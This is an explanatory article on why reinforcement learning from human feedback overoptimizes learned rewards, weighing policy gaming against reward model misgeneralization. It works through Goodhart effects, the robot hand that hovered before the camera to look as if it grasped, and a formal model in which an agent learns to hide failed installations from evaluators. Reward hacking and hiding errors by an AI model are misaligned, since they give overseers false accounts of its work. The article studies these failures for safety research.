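# Reward model misgeneralization or policy gaming: explaining overoptimization of learned rewards

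## How a learned reward is made and how it can fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on tasks that people can judge but cannot easily define. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does, and an algorithm adjusts the system until it scores higher. Nobody has a good formula for a helpful answer, or even for a backflip, so RLHF replaces the formula with a second neural network, called the reward model. The reward model learns from human judgments to predict how good a behaviour is, and its predictions serve as the reward. The system being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action or output.

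Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models and catalogued the ways it goes wrong. In one of these failures, the policy's score keeps rising while its behaviour gets worse. Some accounts attribute this to the policy gaming the reward model, and others to the reward model, a learned predictor, failing on inputs unlike those it had learned from.

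### From an intention to a label

Designers begin with an intended reward, which is whatever they want measured, even if no one can compute it. Evaluators then look at samples of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues showed them pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds each. Most evaluators were contractors who worked from one or two sentences of description and spent three to five seconds on the average pair. They could prefer one clip, rate the two as equal, or say that they could not compare them, which kept the pair out of the data. With a language model, the evaluator reads a prompt and two answers instead.

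If a clip leaves out something important, no function of what the evaluator saw can express how good the behaviour really was, as Casper and colleagues point out. The robot hand in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) won approval this way, by hovering between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp. A label error is a human judgment that departs from the intended reward, whether because the evaluator could not see what happened or for another reason, such as haste. Annotators also disagree. In three language-model projects that Casper and colleagues cite, they agreed with each other or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time.

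### Fitting the reward model

The next step turns a pile of choices into numbers. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for scoring items on the basis of paired comparisons. Let R(A) be the sum of the rewards that the network gives to the successive moments of clip A. The model then puts the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

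which is the same as 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it in this second form for language models, where R is a single score for a whole answer. The rewriting makes one property obvious: only the difference between the two scores counts.

Training then looks for network weights that make the recorded choices probable. It does this by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is

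loss = −μ(A) log P(A over B) − μ(B) log P(B over A)

Here μ records the label. If the evaluator chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. For a tie, both are one half. The total loss is the sum over all pairs in the data.

Suppose the network currently gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The difference of 1 means the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.73. If the evaluator chose A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the evaluator chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, almost three times as strongly. If evaluators chose A in 73 of 100 such pairs, these adjustments would cancel. Scores of 102 and 101 would fit equally well, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the reward model's output to an average of zero before using it. They also assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, since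 people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. That assumption lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

The loss leaves room for two kinds of error. First, it has no term for why the evaluator chose A, so 73 choices for the clip that looks better produce the same gap as 73 choices for the clip that is better. Second, it covers only the pairs in the data. Many different reward functions can fit those pairs and disagree elsewhere, a problem that Casper and colleagues say can persist even with unlimited training data.

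### The optimizer and the policy

Once developers have a reward model, they need an optimizer, a procedure for producing outputs that score higher. Usually this is reinforcement learning, in which the policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Best-of-n sampling is simpler and doesn't change the weights. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

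For language models developers normally add a brake. The objective that Liu and colleagues give is to maximize, averaged over prompts x and answers y,

r(x, y) − τ · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the reference, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for this movement. Casper and colleagues note that without such a penalty, language models in RLHF often produce nonsensical text.

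A reward model can be frozen, meaning it stays fixed while the policy trains, or online, meaning it is retrained on new judgments of the policy's current behavior. The 2017 system was online, with policy training, human comparisons and reward fitting all running at the same time. Developers of language models have often run these stages one after another, so the reward model has to score answers from a policy that did not exist when the evaluators made their judgments.

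Rewards now come from more varied sources. An AI judge may replace the human evaluator, and in mathematics and programming an automatic checker may replace the reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a gap between the score and the intended goal remains with either replacement. An AI judge's blind spots carry over into the reward, and a checker that evaluates only the final answer gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same score.

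### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when further optimization against a learned reward raises the learned reward's score while the intended reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this can happen with best-of-n sampling as well as with reinforcement learning.

The usual graph of overoptimization plots the learned reward and the intended reward against the amount of optimization, often measured as KL divergence from the initial policy. Both curves start at the same point. The learned reward rises throughout, while the intended reward rises more slowly, peaks and then falls. Training is still useful before the peak, although the learned reward overstates the gain, but each further step after the peak does harm even though the learned reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured curves of this shape by using a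 large reward model in place of human evaluators. In ordinary training, developers can't measure the intended reward directly, so they can find points on its curve only by having people look at the outputs.

### Gaming or misgeneralization

The gaming description starts from the policy. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead. On this view, a reward model is another specification with loopholes, and optimization finds them. This explains why the errors are all overestimates, whereas a merely inaccurate predictor would err in both directions. It also explains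 why better optimizers can make matters worse. As Krakovna and colleagues observe, a strong algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would have missed.

Reward model misgeneralization means that the reward model scores a new input in a way that the people who labelled its training data would reject. It can happen because the reward model learns from one distribution of behaviour and then has to score another. Liu and colleagues explain that optimizing against the reward model changes which answers the policy produces, so the policy may come to favour answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data. Accuracy on the old answers does not guarantee accuracy on the new ones. Optimization also concentrates on whichever answers the reward model overrates, so a small average error can become a large loss. The misgeneralization description assumes nothing about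 the policy beyond the ordinary effects of reinforcement learning. It also fits best-of-n sampling well, because that method leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so the policy cannot have learned to game the reward model.

Goal misgeneralization is a different failure from reward model misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a system that competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations although its feedback during training was correct. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and was penalized repeatedly. The policy generalized badly even though the reward was correct throughout, whereas a misgeneralizing reward model gives the policy a wrong reward.

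The gaming and misgeneralization descriptions can both apply to the same failure. Krakovna and colleagues list poor generalization by the reward model among the causes of specification gaming, and Casper and colleagues discuss both "misgeneralization" and "reward hacking" as problems of the reward model. The choice of description still matters in practice because it guides how people try to fix the problem.

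When the labels are wrong, evaluators need a better view of the behaviour, more time or clearer instructions. More labels of the same kind will not help, since a reward model that predicted them perfectly would reproduce the mistake. (By the definition above, such a model has not misgeneralized.) When the labels are sound but the reward model extrapolates badly from them, developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's current outputs, or train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning that the scores are unreliable. A third option is to leave the faulty reward as it is and train the policy with a heavier KL penalty or stop training earlier. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) applies a similar rule to reward hacking in general. It recommends that developers revise the reward if it is flawed and fix the training environment if the agent exploits a bug in it. It concedes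 that the line between these categories is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together specify the task.

### Weak and strong gaming

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "gaming", which has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, a policy games its reward when it earns reward by behaviour that defeats the designers' purpose, regardless of the internal process that produced the behaviour. The Lego arm did this, and it need not have had any notion of a reward function. In the strong sense, the policy must also choose that behaviour because of information it represents about the grader, the process that scores it.

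*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, calling a policy "reward-seeking" only to the extent that it represents the grader, the reward signal or the oversight process and lets beliefs about it guide what it does. A policy can repeatedly collect high reward without meeting that condition. If a strongly gaming policy acquires a new belief about what the grader rewards while the task stays the same, its behaviour changes to fit the belief, whereas a policy that games only in the weak sense behaves as before. A curve of falling intended reward does not test for this, so it is evidence of weak gaming at most. The paper also treats reward-seeking as relative to a setting, since one model may reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training and rely on simple habits in ordinary conversation.

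### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The general principle behind all of this is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, destroys the proxy's relation to that goal.

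| Effect | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. | A basketball team drafts players on height alone. |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. | Longer answers were better in the training data, so the reward model favours length far past the point where it helps. |
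| Causal | Someone raises the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal. | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds length without information. |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals acts on the proxy. | Officials pay a bounty for dead cobras, and people breed cobras to collect it. |

The basketball case comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and both cases about answer length come from Gao and colleagues. The cobra story, set in colonial India, may be a legend.

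For learned rewards, the most consequential distinction is between regressional and extremal effects, which a small calculation by Gao and colleagues illustrates. If the learned reward equals the intended reward plus independent noise, and both the intended reward and the noise are normally distributed, then each unit increase in learned reward raises the expected intended reward by a fixed fraction of a unit. That fraction is the variance of the intended reward divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, the expected intended reward rises half as much as the learned reward. The fraction is never negative, so this kind of noise opens a gap between the two lines of the overoptimization graph but cannot make the intended reward fall. A peak can only come from noise with a different distribution or from another effect. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in their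 own curves mainly to the extremal effect, as the policy's outputs leave the reward model's training distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional effect to interpolation and the extremal effect to extrapolation, and judges the extremal effect harder to anticipate because it sets in abruptly as optimization increases.

The adversarial effect corresponds to gaming in the strong sense when the other agent is the policy itself. Gao and colleagues expected no such effect in their 2022 experiments because they thought their models were not powerful enough to carry out adversarial strategies. They warned that their measured curves might not hold for models that could.

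## The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

In June 2017, OpenAI published a blog post announcing its method of learning from human comparisons. In the "Challenges" section, it described a simulated robot trained to grasp objects. The trained policy moved the hand between the camera and the object, where it looked to the evaluators as though it was grasping the object.

OpenAI presented the case as a problem with what evaluators can judge. It wrote that the method performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct, and that in some domains the method can produce policies that "trick the evaluators".

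The illusion arises because a camera image records the direction light came from but not the distance. In the simplest camera model, a point x centimetres to the side of the lens's axis and z centimetres in front of the lens appears at a position proportional to x/z. A fingertip 10 cm to the side and 100 cm away therefore appears at the same spot as a ball 12 cm to the side and 120 cm away, although about 20 cm of empty space separates them. Evaluators expect to see this overlap in a successful grasp, because a hand that really holds a ball also covers part of it. Someone watching a clip from a fixed camera can't lean over and notice the gap, as they could beside a real robot.

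OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, so that evaluators could easily estimate depth. It mentioned no change to the reward model or the training algorithm.

### Gaps in the record

That is nearly everything OpenAI published about the hand. Krakovna and colleagues credit the animation to the research paper that accompanied the post, but the grasping task appears in neither the paper's main text nor its appendices. In the paper, Christiano and colleagues report eight standard robotics tasks, mostly running and balancing. The closest to grasping is Reacher, in which an arm has to bring a green dot on itself close to a red one. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) did not mention the hand either in *Learning through human feedback*, their account of the same project for DeepMind, OpenAI's partner, published one day before OpenAI's post.

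OpenAI did not say who the evaluators were, how often the hand hovered, how often it grasped successfully once the white lines were in place, or how many comparisons the grasping task used. For scale, the backflip took about 900 comparisons, and the paper's main results with human evaluators on the eight robotics tasks used 700 per task. The animation shows a yellow sphere on a platform and a red sphere floating above it, but OpenAI did not explain the red one or say whether the robot had to lift the object as well as grip it. Lifting would have given evaluators another clue, because a ball that stays on the platform while the hand rises is not in the hand.

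Two missing details matter most for deciding what went wrong: whether evaluators ever labelled clips of hovering, and what the reward model received as input. Christiano and colleagues used two reward model designs. For Atari games, the input was the last four screen images, much the same picture that the evaluators saw. For the robotics tasks, a small network with two layers of 64 units used numerical features of the simulation that were sufficient to compute the tasks' real rewards.

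If the grasping run followed the robotics design, the reward model may have received the 3D positions of the hand and object. It would then have had enough information to recognize hovering but still scored it highly, which points to a problem with the labels or with what the network learned from them. The white lines would not have changed its input, so any improvement must have come through the evaluators' answers. If the run followed the Atari design, depth was as hard for the reward model to determine as it was for the evaluators, and the lines may have helped both. OpenAI explained the lines only as an aid to the evaluators.

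### Labels on the latest behaviour

The published method gives some evidence on whether evaluators labelled clips of the hand hovering. Christiano and colleagues took the clips for comparison from the policy's most recent behaviour. They trained three reward predictors on different samples of the labels. They then generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and sent evaluators the pairs on which the three predictions differed most.

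In the robotics experiments, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy at the start. After that, the labelling rate fell in proportion to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of frames of experience so far. The rate halved by 2 million frames and halved again by 6 million. Christiano and colleagues wanted a reward model that was good early on but could still adapt as the policy reached new situations.

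If the grasping run worked this way, clips of hovering entered the pool soon after the hand began to hover. Evaluators who mistook them for grasps would have preferred them to clips of obvious misses. The next version of the reward model would then have scored hovering higher, and the policy would have hovered more, adding more hovering clips to the pool. With a frozen reward model, no one would have to look at a hovering clip until training was over.

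This makes it likely, but does not prove, that evaluators approved of hovering during training. Because the labelling rate fell, a habit acquired late would have received few labels. Choosing pairs by disagreement could also have hidden the habit, because once all three predictors ranked a hover above a miss, evaluators would rarely have seen that comparison again. A few mistaken approvals early on could then have been enough to make the predictors favour hovering. However, OpenAI's remark about tricking the evaluators suggests that the evaluators saw the behaviour and accepted it.

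The robot hand example also shows the limits of two claims from the same project. Christiano and colleagues wrote that collecting feedback online prevents the system from exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward function. Leike and colleagues wrote that the iterative approach lets a person "spot and correct" undesired behaviour, and they attributed reward hacking in Pong to ending feedback too early. Both claims assume the person can recognize undesired behaviour on the screen. When evaluators mistake it for success, continued feedback makes it more common.

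### Noise and illusion

Most label errors do less damage than this and mostly just increase the number of labels needed. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared human evaluators with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher real reward. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, people did about as well as the program or slightly worse, often matching its results when it had 40% fewer labels. The researchers suggested human error, inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling rates as possible reasons for the gap.

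They can also stop learning altogether. In Qbert, a game about hopping between coloured blocks, an agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, while one trained on synthetic labels eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of Qbert might be too confusing to judge. Nobody mistook the first agent's failure for success, though.

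Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random mistakes but reinforces systematic ones. Suppose evaluators pick the better of two kinds of clip 60% of the time. Ten labels may well mislead the reward model, but a thousand will almost certainly lead it to rank the better kind higher. If evaluators pick the better kind only 40% of the time, a thousand labels will almost certainly produce the wrong ranking, and the reward model becomes more confident in it as the data grow. The method's allowance for 10% random answers covers only mistakes that fall equally on both sides, whereas an optical illusion favours the same side every time.

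The contractors' instructions provided some protection against guesswork, although it is unclear whether the people who judged the hand received similar ones. Contractors were told to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and could answer "can't tell". They were also told to expect many such answers in the pendulum task, because the pendulum often swung off the screen. An evaluator can tell that something is missing from an empty screen, but has no such warning when the hand is hovering, and may sincerely report having witnessed a grasp.

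The appendix shows that Christiano and colleagues had already met a related problem. The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalize large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. The researchers removed those penalties because a human supervisor can't see torques directly, so a reward that includes them represents human preferences poorly. They could do without the torque penalty, but they couldn't drop depth from a grasping task, since a hand at the wrong depth isn't grasping anything. The remaining option was to make depth visible.

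### Three accounts of the hand

Later researchers have used the hand to illustrate different points. In their survey of specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator". They class it as a case of inaccurate human feedback, separate from poor generalization by the reward model. They also attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task, so it can occur even when the learning algorithm has no flaw. They suggest that additional feedback can correct attempts to exploit the reward model, but in this case the feedback has to come from people who can see the gap between hand and object.

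Gao and colleagues mention the hand in a footnote to their list of limitations. Their experiments measure overoptimization that arises when a reward model differs from the labels. The hand is their example of a second source, a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, which they call the main limitation of their work. The experiments exclude this mismatch by design, because the large reward model that stands in for human evaluators also defines the true reward, so its labels are correct by definition. If that large model gave high scores to answers that merely look good, the curve for "true" reward would rise along with the curve for learned reward, and the failure would appear on the graph as a success.

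A third account focuses on the evaluator. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) cite the hand as a case in which people misinterpreted what they saw, and develop a mathematical theory of RLHF for evaluators who see only part of what happens. Their main concern is software. Users don't see much of what an AI assistant does in web pages and command lines, yet their thumbs-up can still become training data.

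Saying that the hand "fooled" people suggests that it had a plan, while saying that people "misinterpreted" it suggests that they made a mistake. In the robotics experiments that Christiano and colleagues published, training began with a randomly initialized policy, with no prior knowledge of cameras or people. If the hand began the same way, trial and error could have produced the hovering without any model of the evaluator. This would be gaming in the weak sense, and nothing OpenAI published indicates anything stronger.

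### A model of an evaluator who sees only part

Lang and colleagues describe an episode by its full sequence of states, s, meaning everything that happened in the environment. The true return G(s) is the total reward that the episode deserves. The evaluator does not see s. They see an observation O(s), such as a video or a log file, and several different episodes may produce the same observation. From what they see they form a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability they give to each episode s′ that might have occurred. The value they place on the episode is then an average over those possibilities:

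G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators choose between two episodes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, but with G_obs, the return as it looks to the evaluator, in place of the true return G. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if they reflected G. So when each state always produces the same observation, a reward model trained on unlimited comparison data learns G_obs, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. A policy that is optimal for this reward model maximizes J_obs, its average apparent return, whereas the designers wanted it to maximize J, its average true return.

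The gap between the two returns can run in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define two errors for each episode:

overestimation error E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return than a reference policy. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true return than the reference policy. In the second case, the policy gives up true return to make its work look as good as it is. One of the paper's examples is an assistant that prints a long installation log, which the user would rather not read, to prove that the installation succeeded.

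Their central theorem concerns two policies. One is best for true return but not for apparent return, and the other is best for apparent return but not for true return. If each state always produces the same observation, the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first. The proof is short. For any single episode, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's episodes gives

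average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

Moving from the truly best policy to the apparently best one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side grows. The left-hand side must grow too, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. Combined with the changes in J_obs and J, a rise in overestimation meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation meets the definition of overjustification.

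Lang and colleagues use "deceptive" in a technical sense, based on a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Their formal test uses only returns and errors, so a policy can meet it without representing the evaluator at all. Overestimation alone doesn't show that training went wrong, since they construct cases in which the best available policy looks better than it is and others in which a poor policy looks worse than it is. Training favours whatever has a high apparent return, and it goes wrong only when the behaviour that appears best differs from the one that is best.

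The model also simplifies human evaluators, who don't actually calculate expected returns. In a complicated environment, they hold beliefs about a few relevant features, such as whether the hand is touching the ball, rather than about complete sequences of states. Lang and colleagues acknowledge both points, but they consider their assumptions optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

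In Lang and colleagues' software example, whether RLHF teaches an agent to hide errors can depend on how strongly the evaluator suspects it of doing so. The agent has to install a graphics driver and then a second package, and it can suppress the error message if the second installation fails. Stopping after the driver is worth 1, a visible failure of the second step brings the total to −4, and a hidden failure brings it to −4 − r, where r is a penalty for hiding it. Stopping early and hiding a failure leave identical logs. An evaluator who assigns probability p to a hidden failure therefore values such a log at 1 − p(5 + r), which exceeds the −4 of a visible failure whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). With a penalty of 5, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors if the evaluator's p is below one half. This holds even when the second installation fails so often that the agent would do better to stop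 after the driver. When Lang and colleagues ran the example with a simulated evaluator, the agent's behaviour switched where the formula predicted.

### The hand in numbers

The same model applies to the hand, but OpenAI published none of the quantities needed to apply it, so the numbers below are invented. A real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0. The policy can attempt a grasp, which succeeds 30% of the time, or hover, which produces a convincing picture 95% of the time. Otherwise, either action ends in a visible miss. A real grasp and a convincing hover look the same in a flat picture, and evaluators believe with probability 0.9 that such a picture shows a real grasp.

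| | Attempting a grasp | Hovering |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a picture that looks like a grasp | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| True return | 0.30 | 0 |
| Belief that the picture shows a real grasp, without depth cue | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Apparent return without depth cue | 0.27 | 0.855 |
| Belief that the picture shows a real grasp, with depth cue | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Apparent return with depth cue | 0.27 | 0.0475 |

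Without the cue, attempting a grasp has an apparent return of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and hovering has 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A policy trained on apparent return will hover, although hovering achieves nothing. This policy shows deceptive inflation relative to one that attempts grasps, because its average overestimation error is 0.855 and the other's is 0. It also technically shows overjustification, because evaluators slightly undervalue real grasps, giving them 0.9 instead of 1, and a policy that never grasps anything avoids this error.

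With the depth cue, evaluators still recognize real grasps but mistake hovering for grasping with probability only 0.05. Hovering's score falls to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, well below grasping's 0.27, which reverses their order. The policy, the training algorithm and the instructions can all stay the same.

A reward model that has learned the first set of labels perfectly scores every convincing picture 0.9 above a visible miss, because evaluators value it that much, and so it rewards hovering. Nothing in its training would reveal a problem. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the comparisons for each predictor to test it on labels it had not trained on, but those labels would contain the same illusion, so the predictor would do well on them. The three predictors would also agree with each other, and neither more comparisons nor a larger network would stop the model from rewarding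 hovering.

Telling the evaluators to be more suspicious would not help either. In the software example, an honest failure left a distinct log, so suspicion could make it more attractive than hiding. Here a real grasp and a hover produce the same picture, so doubt lowers the value of both in proportion. If the evaluators' belief that the picture shows a real grasp falls from 0.9 to 0.1, attempting a grasp looks worth 0.03 and hovering 0.095, and hovering still wins by the same ratio. If evaluators instead rated the convincing picture below a visible miss, a policy trained on those answers would avoid real grasps as well. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example of the same problem, in which two outcomes look identical and no pattern of answers from the evaluator leads RLHF to the best policy.

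A depth cue works by making a grasp and a hover look different, and it doesn't have to be perfect. With these numbers, grasping has the higher apparent return once the belief that a hovering hand has grasped the object falls below about 0.28. But this threshold depends on the policy's skill. Early in training, when an attempted grasp might succeed only 5% of the time, its apparent return is 0.045, slightly less than the 0.0475 for hovering even with the cue. A cue that works for a skilled policy may therefore be too weak early in training, and a policy that starts hovering then may practise grasping too little to improve.

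### Correcting for the evaluator's belief

One might hope to leave the picture alone and correct the labels by calculation. If developers knew that evaluators believe in the convincing picture with probability 0.9, they could build this into the reward model. Lang and colleagues examine this idea and find that it works only in some environments. In the invented example, the comparisons show that the convincing picture is worth 0.9 more than a miss. Counting a miss as 0, and writing g for the value of a real grasp and h for the value of a hover, this means

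0.9g + 0.1h = 0.9

The intended values, g = 1 and h = 0, satisfy the equation, but so do g = 0.5 and h = 4.5, which would make hovering far better than grasping. No number of comparisons can distinguish them, because evaluators with either set of values would give the same answers. Lang and colleagues call what the comparisons leave undetermined the *ambiguity* of the return.

The depth cue supplies a second equation. Evaluators now see a different picture when the hand hovers, and they give it a value of 0.05, so

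0.05g + 0.95h = 0.05

Only g = 1 and h = 0 satisfy both. With the cue and a correct account of the evaluators' beliefs, the labels fully determine the intended values, even though the evaluators are still unsure what they see.

In four small experiments with a simulated evaluator, Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that knew the evaluator's beliefs. The standard version never found the best policy, while the informed version found it in three experiments. The researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because their theory had left the answer undetermined. Doing the same with people would require knowing what each evaluator believes on seeing each clip. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. They also suggest ways to avoid modelling beliefs, such as combining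 many cheap judgments with a few expensive ones from people who can see everything.

Beliefs are also hard to determine because the right belief depends on the policy. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knew exactly which policy had produced a clip and reasoned perfectly, the average apparent return would equal the true one, and hovering would gain nothing. They call that assumption unrealistic. An evaluator who has watched the hand for an hour may instead rely on how often convincing pictures have shown a real grasp so far. Suppose, in the invented example, that an early policy attempts a grasp in 97 of 100 episodes and drifts into a hover in the other 3. About 29 episodes end in a real grasp and about 3 in a convincing hover, so a belief of 0.9 that a convincing picture shows a real grasp is almost exactly right for that policy. Once training has turned every episode into a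 hover, an evaluator who still holds that belief is wrong about every convincing picture.

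## How a changing policy takes the reward model beyond its training data

The evaluator in the last example held a belief that was right for the early policy but wrong for the later one. A reward model can fail in the same way even if every label is correct, because training moves the policy away from the outputs that evaluators compared. The case for misgeneralization rests mainly on this change in the reward model's inputs, called policy-induced distribution shift.

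### Average error under a new policy

Let e be an output's learned reward minus its intended reward, so e is positive when the reward model overrates the output. Let w be the output's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the initial policy. If training makes an output ten times as likely, its w is 10.

The average error under the trained policy is the sum, over all outputs, of the trained probability times e. The trained probability equals the initial probability times w, so the same sum is also an average over the initial policy's outputs, written E₀:

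average error under the trained policy = E₀[w · e]

This works as long as the initial policy could have produced everything that the trained one produces. Language models meet that condition, at least formally, because they give every possible answer some probability above zero. The average of w itself is 1, since it adds up the trained policy's probabilities. Subtracting the initial average error therefore leaves a covariance:

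change in average error = E₀[w · e] − E₀[w] · E₀[e] = Cov₀(w, e)

The reward model's average error on the policy's outputs grows to the extent that training makes overrated outputs more likely. If the changes in probability are uncorrelated with the errors, the average error does not change, however far the policy has moved.

The change in average error is also better defined than the average error itself. Only differences between scores affect the fit, so adding 100 to every score would leave the fit and the covariance unchanged but raise the average error by 100 under both policies.

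A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), which gives a limit on the damage:

|Cov₀(w, e)| ≤ √χ² · SD₀(e)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, E₀[(w − 1)²], which is the variance of w. Like KL divergence, it measures how far the trained policy has moved from the initial one. The other factor, SD₀(e), measures how much the reward model's errors vary across the initial policy's outputs.

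### One rare mistake

A reward model might overrate one type of output by 5 points and score everything else correctly. If the initial policy produces this type once in a thousand outputs, the average error is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. If training raises that share to half, the average error becomes 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, even though the reward model has not changed. The type's w is 500, χ² is about 249 and SD₀(e) is about 0.158. The limit on the increase in average error is therefore about 2.5, which this example reaches.

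Whether the intended reward falls depends on how bad this type of output really is. In the table below, it is worth −3 but scores 2. Half of the remaining outputs are good, worth 1, and half are poor, worth −1. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact form of the best policy for the KL-penalized objective. This policy multiplies each output's initial probability by exp(score/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Lowering τ therefore means optimizing harder.

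| | Initial policy | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the overrated type | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 9.9% | 50% |
| Average learned reward | 0.002 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Average intended reward | −0.003 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.61 | −1.00 |
| Average error | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 2.5 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 3.1 |
| χ² divergence | 0 | 0.59 | 1.1 | 10 | 249 |

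At first the policy mostly replaces poor outputs with good ones, and both the learned and intended rewards rise. The overrated type grows fastest, but it starts so rare that it has little effect until the poor outputs are almost gone. After that, the policy can raise the learned reward only by replacing good outputs with overrated ones. The intended reward peaks near τ = 0.5 and then falls below its starting value. An error on one output in a thousand is enough to produce this entire overoptimization curve.

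Best-of-n sampling also selects an output of the overrated type half the time when n is 693, because that many samples have an even chance of including at least one, and it scores higher than all the others.

### Why held-out accuracy misses it

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons that they kept out of its training data. Those comparisons come from the same policy as the training data, so only about two of the two thousand outputs in a thousand comparisons will belong to the overrated type. If the reward model gets both of their comparisons wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points. In a test of that size, a measured accuracy of 70% typically varies by about 1.4 points through chance alone, and roughly one such test in seven will contain no output of the type. Accuracy also doesn't reflect the size of a mistake. Overrating a bad answer by 5 points of reward lowers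 accuracy no more than overrating it just enough to reverse one comparison.

Accuracy has also been a poor guide to policy performance in experiments. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation, in a synthetic setting, between the accuracy of reward models and the performance of policies optimized against them. Reward models of similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. They interpret this through regressional Goodhart, the selection of noise along with quality. Their result therefore shows that the usual accuracy test misses something, but not that the missing part is distribution shift.

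*RewardBench 2* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It introduces a benchmark for reward models and also uses a range of them to train a language model with 8 billion parameters. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning, or was built on a different base model from the policy's. These mismatches existed before the first training step, so changes in the policy did not cause them. But the results support the premise that a reward model can do well on a benchmark and still perform poorly outside its training data.

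### Typical and extreme outputs

The initial policy did sometimes produce the rare type in the table, but optimization can also lead to outputs that it would practically never produce. *Embedded Agency* describes this as leaving "the realm of the typical", which is when extremal Goodhart occurs. Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms, model insufficiency and change in regime.

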